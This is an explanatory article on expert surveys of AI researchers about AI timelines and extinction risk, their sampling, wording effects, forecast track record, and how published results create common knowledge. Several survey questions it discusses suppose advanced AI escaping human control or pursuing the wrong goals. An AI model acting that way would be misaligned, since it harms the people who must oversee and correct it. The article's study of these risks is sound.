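# Surveys of machine-learning researchers about AI timelines and risk: what they are for, and whether they create common knowledge

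## The surveys, and what common knowledge means

Surveys of machine-learning researchers collect their guesses about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities and how badly that could turn out. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Readers outside the field mostly take the results as forecasts. Researchers can also use them to learn what their colleagues think, which they have few other ways of finding out.

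Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. She has never mentioned this at work and does not know whether her colleagues would agree or laugh. Then she reads *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Reading this may not change her own estimate, but it probably changes what she believes her colleagues think about the risk, and perhaps what she believes they would think of her if she spoke up. How much a published survey changes such beliefs depends on distinctions that philosophers and economists drew decades before the first ESPAI.

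### Who answered, and when

AI researchers have been answering such questions for half a century. In 1973 the computer scientist Donald Michie reported on a poll of 67 colleagues in Britain and America. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe this poll and several later ones. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 100 of 123 voters said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Conference polls in 2009 and 2011 drew 21 and 35 respondents.

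Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, wanted a broader sample. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. They got 170 replies. The mean probability given to an existential catastrophe was 24 percent among participants in the general-intelligence conferences and 8 percent among the most-cited authors.

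Grace and her co-authors instead fixed the population in advance. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the ESPAI team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at the leading ones. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. The political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, analysed more than four thousand replies from researchers who had written AI preprints.

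In October 2025, Grace was still promising the results of the 2024 ESPAI "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. AI Impacts has since published a summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figure is probably the number of respondents in 2024, since no earlier round had 1,580.

| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 170 |
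| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Authors at leading venues | 1,580 (probably) |

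The list is not complete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts the Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel among the major surveys. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

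### What the ESPAI asks

One of the two topics that get the most attention is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. In 2023 their combined answers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A companion question about "full automation of labor" covers occupations instead of tasks, and respondents' dates for it are decades later.

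Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI before the ESPAI, for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The ESPAI's definition is stricter, requiring a machine to do every task better and more cheaply than people do. A machine could meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second, so the dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey should not be compared with the ESPAI's as if they were forecasts of the same event.

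The other topic is catastrophe. In the extinction questions, respondents estimate the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one of three versions at random. The first is about future AI advances in general, the second is only about human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third sets a limit of 100 years. Every respondent also gives a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes of HLMI, with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median answer was 10 percent on one of these four questions and 5 percent on the others.

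The common shorthand for this, "Researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction", is a little too strong. The organisers chose the broader wording because they cared about any outcome that effectively ends humanity, whether or not everybody dies. Grace concedes that this leaves open how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

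### Why the organisers run them

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom wanted to know "what the distribution of opinions actually is" on superintelligent machines, which some people expected within a few decades and others dismissed as science fiction. They did not expect the answers to be very reliable as predictions. They noted that forecasts of human-level AI tend to place it about 25 years ahead, no matter when the forecasts are made.

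The ESPAI team also hopes its surveys will help institutions plan for AI. The paper on the 2016 round gave public policy as its reason, since governments can adapt to advances in AI only if somebody anticipates them. Grace and colleagues extend this reasoning to companies and universities, but with caveats. They consider AI researchers well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and how it has developed. But these researchers are not trained forecasters, and they may know little about the non-technical factors that speed up or slow down AI. Grace and colleagues call the predictions "one important piece of the puzzle" and warn against treating them as a reliable guide.

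Grace has another reason for the survey, which would hold even if every date in it were worthless. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparably final disaster, although others have often assumed or said that none do. If none did, she writes in the AI Impacts FAQ, the public would have good reason to relax. She adds that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on what will happen. She would rather they draw on the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than on the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

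O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to correct roughly the opposite impression. They suspected that a few powerful voices had come to stand for the whole field. They also object to surveys that ask for probabilities of catastrophe, because they think such surveys hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. So they included an open question asking what one thing about AI most worried respondents. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while about 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. This does not contradict the ESPAI, because a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which she can already see happening.

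These aims require different things of the data. Forecasts are useful only if they are roughly right. Describing opinion in the field requires a representative sample, but the opinions themselves can be wrong. A few hundred sincere answers would be enough to refute the claim that nobody in AI is worried. Grace directs that refutation at the public, but researchers can hold the same mistaken belief about one another, and the consequences for them are more personal.

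### Three colleagues, some letters and an announcement

Ruth, Igor and Dana share an office at an AI laboratory. Each of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent or more. That is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. Each also has second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. All three mistakenly think the other two would find the worry silly. Nobody brings it up, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they are unconcerned.

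Social psychologists call this pattern pluralistic ignorance, a term that goes back to work by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport in 1931. Most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. Pluralistic ignorance requires a false second-order belief, so the term does not apply if Ruth simply has no idea what Igor thinks.

It is unclear whether real laboratories resemble this office. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear. This is one person's testimony, but it suggests that they did not hide their fear from some colleagues, so any ignorance of it may have been mostly outside the laboratories.

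Back in the office, all three answer an anonymous poll. The pollster then emails each of them separately to say that all three answered 5 percent or more. That ends the pluralistic ignorance. Everyone now knows the result, which is called mutual knowledge. But Ruth doesn't know whether Igor and Dana got an email too. For all she knows, Igor still believes that Dana would laugh at the idea, and if Ruth raises it at lunch, he may scoff at her to save face in front of Dana. So Ruth may well keep quiet, even though she knows they both agree with her.

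The pollster could write again and tell each of them that the other two had received the first email. Then everyone would know that everyone knows the result. But Ruth would not know that Igor got this second email, so she would not know whether he realises that she has heard the result. A third round of emails would close that gap but leave another one a level up, and so would every later round.

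Alternatively, the pollster walks in while all three are at their desks and reads the result aloud. Ruth hears it, sees Igor and Dana hear it, and sees them see her. Now the result is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Let p be the result and let E(p) mean that everyone knows p. The first round of emails makes E(p) true, and the second makes E(E(p)) true. Common knowledge requires every statement in the infinite series E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), and so on, to be true.

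The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the concept of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, explained that a suitable public event is enough to create it, so nobody has to run through an infinite series in their head. On his account, everyone must have reason to believe that the event took place, the event must indicate to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it must also indicate to everyone the fact in question. The announcement in the office meets these conditions. The first emails don't meet even the first condition, because none of the three has reason to believe that the other emails went out.

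Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, formally defined the concept in 1976. He used it to prove that people who start from the same probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. His definition can be described as a search through possible situations. The search starts from the actual situation and adds every situation that Ruth, Igor or Dana cannot rule out. For each of those, it adds the situations that any of the three could not rule out if they were in it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation the search reaches. After the first emails, the search reaches an exception in two steps. Ruth cannot rule out that Igor got no email, and if he had got none, he could not rule out that his colleagues are unworried. After the announcement there is no such path, because all three heard the same words and saw each other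 hear them.

How far up the series people need to go depends on what they want to do. If Ruth only wants to correct her opinion of Igor, the first email is enough. If she wants to raise the subject at lunch, it helps to know that the others know. Joint action requires going furthest. If each of the three would refuse to work on a project only if the other two also refused, each has to be confident that the others will refuse, and that the others are confident too.

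People in AI have begun to think about their public statements in this way. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which declares that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The center remarked in its introduction that such concerns can be difficult to voice, and it meant the statement to help with that. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

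Unlike people who sign a statement, the ESPAI's respondents are anonymous, so Ruth can learn from the published results what half the field thinks without learning what Igor thinks. She also reads the results alone, so she cannot see who else has read them.

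## How far the published numbers can be trusted

Ruth cannot ask the respondents what they meant, so she has to judge the numbers by how the ESPAI team produced them. She can use the 5 percent figure for extinction as a forecast or as a report of her colleagues' opinions, but it may be reliable for only one of those uses.

### From the invitation to the headline

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked.

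The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and deliberately did not mention risk, since people who know that a survey is about catastrophe may answer it, or ignore it, for that reason. But the emails carried some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could guess that the survey would ask about risk.

The team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to a pilot group of about a thousand people and nothing to another group of the same size. More people answered in the group offered money, so the team then offered everyone $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. After at least four reminders, 2,778 people, or 15 percent of those with working addresses, had answered at least one question.

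No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. About half of the respondents got the general version of the extinction question, and a quarter got each of the other two. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, 95 percent of respondents answered one of the three versions. Some readers saw that the count for any single version was far below the total of 2,778 and wrongly concluded that most people had skipped the subject. Because the versions were assigned at random, each group is a fair sample of all the respondents, and splitting them only makes the results somewhat less precise.

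Turning answers into a date takes more work. Each respondent who got the HLMI question gave three points, for example a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 50 percent within 25 and 90 percent within 60. The team discarded answers that made no sense, including 555 answers to the various timing questions in which the probability fell as time went on. It entered "never" as 100 million years. It then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100 percent, and averaged the curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t), ..., Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that n respondents give to HLMI arriving by year t, the combined forecast is

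F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + ... + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline year is the one in which F(t) reaches 50 percent. With 1,714 usable answers, that year was 2047. It need not be a year that many respondents had in mind. If one researcher gives HLMI a 95 percent chance by 2047, another 50 percent and another 5 percent, the average is 50 percent, although they agree about very little. Other ways of combining the answers are possible, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the choice between them as a research question of its own.

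### What the 5 percent is

The extinction questions need no curves, because each respondent gives a single probability. Among the 1,321 people who got the general version in 2023, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Five researchers answering 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent would produce the same median and mean. The two high answers raise the mean, but the median would still be 5 percent if the 55 became 99.

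Neither figure means that 5 percent of researchers expect extinction. Three of the five respondents in the example give extinction at least a 5 percent chance. In the survey, 47 percent of those who got the general version of the question put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean suits someone who considers all the respondents equally credible and wants to pool their opinions into one probability. Of the ESPAI's two best-known results, the HLMI date comes from an average of everyone's probabilities and the extinction figure is a median. If the team had averaged the extinction answers too, the headline figure would have been 16 percent.

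### How much depends on the wording

The ESPAI team has always asked for dates in two ways. It gives half the respondents a probability and asks for the number of years, and gives the other half a number of years and asks for the probability. If researchers had settled views, the two sets of answers would roughly match, but in 2016 they did not. Respondents asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30 percent.

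Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, described an even larger gap. Some respondents got no question about HLMI. They estimated when machines could do several particular jobs, and then when machines could do all jobs. These were the medians in 2016:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI (every task) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
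| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 30% (40 years) | 3% (50 years) |

The two estimates for the next 20 years differ by a factor of a thousand, and in the wrong direction. Full automation of labor is about what machines could do, not what employers adopt, and a machine that can do every task can do every job. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But in 2023 the combined forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. By then the contradiction had lasted through three rounds of the survey.

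Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and occupations questions get different answers. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that only people who get the occupations version must first think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Testing the questions suggested to the team that people may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may answer about when employers will actually replace workers. The survey data cannot show whether thinking through particular jobs makes people more realistic or fixes their attention on the hardest cases.

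In 2023, the answers still depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. Those who gave years put the 50 percent point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The team does not know which wording is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight and arrives at 2047. That figure therefore depends on the team's weighting as well as the researchers' answers.

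A less direct method gave an estimate close to the HLMI answers. The team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years. This is some reason to take the HLMI dates more seriously than the dates for full automation, but a limited one, since nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

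Answers about extinction vary less with the wording, but they also contain a contradiction. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the loss-of-control question and 5 percent for the general one, and the means were 19.4 and 16.2 percent. The 2022 answers had the same pattern. Psychologists have found this effect in other subjects, where people sometimes judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it.

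The most dramatic evidence comes from outside the ESPAI. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues published an experiment with college graduates. They told some participants the odds of various rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". This cut the estimates nearly a millionfold. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5 percent might mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

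Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting this. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and seems unlikely to enter 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or far more, and those answers can hardly all be attempts to express a tiny probability. As far as Grace knows, only one study has found the effect, and even if it is real, the lower answers may not be better. She also points out that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare dangers, give numbers similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's.

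These are good replies to the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and fail to write it down, but they are weaker against the possibility that many respondents have no number in mind until they are asked. Grace and colleagues suggest that training in quantitative work may protect AI researchers from such large swings, but AI researchers produced the thousandfold gap in 2016. The ESPAI team could test this by giving the lightning version to a random part of its next sample.

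### The people who did not answer

Among researchers with a working address, 85 percent did not answer, and they may think differently from the 15 percent who did. The survey cannot rule out this non-response bias, but some arithmetic shows how strong it would have to be to change the results. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI. If researchers with that opinion were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, their true share of the field would be 50 percent, and any bias stronger than this fairly modest one would push the field's median below 5 percent. Even if they were three times as likely to answer, which would be a very strong bias, a large minority of the field, about 31 percent, would still take the risk this seriously.

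Response rates do sometimes differ between groups by a factor of 1.4. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to answer as the average invitee. But these gaps only distort the result if the groups also differ in opinion, and mostly they did not. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median estimate for extinction. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, almost the same share as among everyone else, though the share was 48 percent among respondents with 20 or more years in their field. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad,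 but they are only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia answered less often than others and gave higher estimates of extinction, so getting more of them to answer would probably have raised the numbers.

None of this measures whether people stayed away because of their opinions, but the behaviour of those who opened the survey gives a hint. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who started answering, 95 percent reached the end. If talk of extinction put off a large part of the field, more people should have quit when they came to it.

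Some people certainly did stay away on purpose. In 2024 the team let people who declined say why. Only a dozen or so replied, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Grace thinks such motives might account for about a tenth of non-respondents, although she doubts the share is that high. If it was a tenth in 2023, if all of these people would have answered below 5 percent, and if the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, then the proportion of researchers giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to about 53 percent, and the median would not change.

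Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them "very little" or "a little" (which the questionnaire explained as "It has come up in conversation a few times") also gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction. The median was 9 percent among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire because of it, so AI-safety enthusiasts are probably not the source of the 5 percent.

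However, this check can detect only one kind of bias. If sceptics did not respond, they would also be missing from the group that had thought little about the question, and that group's median would be too high as well. The result also makes the figure less useful as a forecast, because people who have barely thought about the question give the same number as the field as a whole.

(The comparison by amount of thought needs some care. According to one table by Grace and colleagues, 71 percent of the people who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. According to another, the median for such people was 5 percent. Both cannot be right, and the medians fit better with the other results.)

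In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the 2023 survey left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on the ethics of AI. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to answer, since they get less email. The citation figures mostly resolve the concern about junior people. On the venues, the team can reply that adding four in 2023 made little difference, since respondents from the new venues and those from NeurIPS and ICML put the 50 percent point for HLMI within about three months of each other. But the four additions were general AI venues, so this doesn't show what ethics researchers would have answered. FAccT and AIES are much smaller than NeurIPS, so including them would probably not have moved the median far, but it would have made the survey more representative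 of the people who work on AI.

Results from other teams vary more than those from the ESPAI's own rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These surveys, both cited by Grace and colleagues, make it hard to insist on the ESPAI's median of 5 percent rather than 2, but they support the conclusion that a substantial minority of researchers is concerned.

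### Complaints about the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear for humanity's survival. For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

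He is right about the question on long-run outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 10 percent chance of ever existing and, if it does exist, a 50 percent chance of being a disaster. She has to answer 50 percent, although she thinks the overall danger is only 5 percent. But the three extinction questions don't assume that HLMI will exist, and their mean answers were higher, between 14 and 19 percent, compared with 9 percent for an extremely bad outcome given HLMI. If the assumption had inflated the answers, the extinction questions should have had the lower means. The format may be one reason they didn't, since the question about outcomes makes respondents divide 100 percent among five possibilities, from extremely good to extremely bad.

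Dietterich argued more broadly that asking about extinction promotes the idea. The order of the questions limits this somewhat, because half of the respondents first answered questions about more ordinary dangers such as misinformation and inequality. Still, asking for the probability of human extinction implies that the answer is worth recording. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. It is hard to see how a survey could do so without mentioning that risk.

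Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism or making clear what the imagined AI could do or when. One of the three extinction questions does name a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and it got the highest answers. A separate set of questions presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. So respondents did consider at least one mechanism. But van Erven is right that the headline number covers any route to disaster that a respondent happened to think of. It therefore doesn't show what the field thinks is likely to go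 wrong, which a government would need to know to prevent the disaster.

Some critics also distrust the survey because of its funders' links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

### A larger survey with different methods

O’Donovan and colleagues, who object to asking for probabilities of catastrophe at all, also complain that the ESPAI treats researchers as people with special access to the future. Their own survey has more respondents than the ESPAI, but a smaller part of the people they invited took part:

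| | ESPAI 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (8%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, counting only people whose answers were analysed. Both figures are well below the ESPAI's response rate. A sample with a low response rate is not necessarily biased, but there is more room for bias, and Grace notes that the team seems not to have reported any attempt to measure it. She also objects that the choice of whom to survey was not transparent. This objection is harder to accept, at least for the 2026 paper, where the team explains that it drew authors at random from preprints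 in four AI categories posted between January 2020 and February 2024. The sample therefore included social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields, groups the ESPAI mostly misses.

Their best-known result, that 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry, also depends on how the answers were categorized. The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories and counted "alignment and control", meaning keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, separately, at 4 percent. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that the 3 percent figure is therefore incomplete. Together, the two categories would come to at most 7 percent, which is still small and about the same as the share who were most worried about jobs.

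The two teams disagree about which question is worth asking much more than their respondents disagree about AI. When the ESPAI's respondents rate worries instead of estimating probabilities, the results look rather similar to the other survey's. In 2023, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios listed. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh. Most respondents in both surveys were also hopeful overall. In the ESPAI, 68 percent thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, and in the other survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

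### The forecasts against events

Even a perfect sample of researchers could be wrong about the future. Many of the ESPAI's respondents must be wrong, because their answers differ so widely that few can be close to the truth. The average of many poor guesses is sometimes good, so the combined forecasts might still be useful. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

The 2016 round included 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. An early check by the survey's organisers, *atari early*, had mixed results. AI had managed one Atari task ahead of the forecast, but was still losing to people at Angry Birds, which respondents had given a 50 percent chance within four years. (The organisers of an Angry Birds contest for AI cited the forecast on their website as pressure to do better.)

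Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 tasks. By his estimate, the respondents' median forecasts implied that AI would have managed about nine of them by early 2023, and he judged that it had managed ten. He also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19. Multiplying or dividing all their forecast times by 1.5 would have given a score of about 0.26. Levermore later changed his mind about two of the tasks, which worsened the respondents' score to 0.21.

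So the researchers judged the general pace of progress well, but they were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Someone who knew only that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks, and so gave each a 31 percent chance, would also have scored about 0.21. Text and coding advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

Levermore warned that being right about the next few years may not mean being right about the next few decades. A later analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives some support to this. It covered predictions about 2025 by 421 people, mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. They expected the combined revenue of three leading AI companies to reach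 $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so forecasters can agree about the next year, and be equally right about it, while disagreeing by decades about HLMI.

The 2023 round included harder tasks, and AI can already do some of them. Grace and colleagues reported even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, working from specifications, and the same odds that it could fine-tune a language model after a one-sentence instruction. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the best AI solved 81 percent of the problems in a well-known test of real software repairs, and scored above the human experts' baseline on a set of machine-learning problems that included fine-tuning a small language model. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than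 90 percent of the company's code contributions the month before, under the direction of engineers. None of these results is for the payment site exactly as the survey described it, but it would be surprising if AI still could not build it. The 2028 forecast for coding looks about right or a little late.

In mathematics the respondents were far too cautious. They gave even odds that AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, by 2045, and that it would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the computer-checked proof in 88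 hours. The survey had specified that the AI must work without further human input, and whether it did is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. However that is resolved, AI took three years to reach a result that the respondents had expected to take about 27.

A forecast of 50 percent by 2050 allows for earlier dates, so one surprise does not refute it. But the respondents were also wrong about which tasks would be hard. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a famous problem in mathematics.

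The mathematics is a reason to move the 2047 date for HLMI earlier, but not necessarily by much, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including those that take longest to automate. The respondents expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house, and robotics is one of the areas where they had earlier been too optimistic. The survey's date for AI producing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference was 2042. That may prove much too late, but AI had not clearly reached that standard by the middle of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues described agents that did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers behind those questions rejected both results.

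No comparable record exists for the extinction estimates, and none can exist in time to be useful. The nearest substitute is to ask people who have forecast other things well. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave a median 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. But Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with dangerous biology. Their lower number is a reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement of the danger, but it doesn't show that AI researchers misreported their beliefs in the survey.

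## What researchers think their colleagues believe

The ESPAI measures what its respondents think, but not whether they already knew one another's views. Finding that out requires asking each person both what she thinks and what she expects her colleagues to say. In 2022 a team of language researchers did this for 32 controversial statements, including four about advanced AI and its largest effects on society.

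### How beliefs about colleagues shape research

A researcher's colleagues review her papers and decide whether to hire her, so if she misjudges what they believe, she may change her work for no good reason. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks the field does not value it and reviewers will reject papers about it. Other authors may defend a claim at length because they think it is provocative, when most readers already accept it, or treat a premise as settled and lose the many readers who doubt it.

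Researchers can also sustain a mistaken belief about their colleagues by avoiding a topic. If everyone who would like to work on it stays away, the shortage of papers looks like evidence that nobody is interested. This pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone saying anything false.

The history of AI offers a possible example. The field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and other computer scientists often regarded it with suspicion. According to a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), even many machine-learning researchers used to avoid calling their work "artificial intelligence" and stressed its statistical rigour instead. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers who were privately worried about advanced AI at the time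 therefore had a professional reason not to mention it, though this doesn't show that there were many of them.

David Bourget and David Chalmers saw a related problem in philosophy, where papers often make sweeping claims about what philosophers think. In a passage that Michael and colleagues quote, they suggest that a field's "received wisdom", the view an author can assume without arguing for it, may depend on "what most people think most people think". Most people in a field could reject a view and still treat it as the default because each believes the others accept it.

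In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views on the main questions in philosophy. They also ran a separate "metasurvey" that asked philosophers what they believed their colleagues thought. Comparing the two would show where the received wisdom about the profession was wrong. Michael and colleagues took the idea from them.

### Why a researcher's impression of the field can be wrong

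Researchers learn what the field thinks from nearby colleagues, conference talks, panel discussions and social media, none of which gives them a fair sample. People tend to work and talk with others who resemble them, and speakers who are already prominent or controversial get most of the attention. In 2017, when AI risk seemed to be becoming a mainstream concern among researchers, Grace remarked that it was hard to tell whether the opinions being voiced were those of "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

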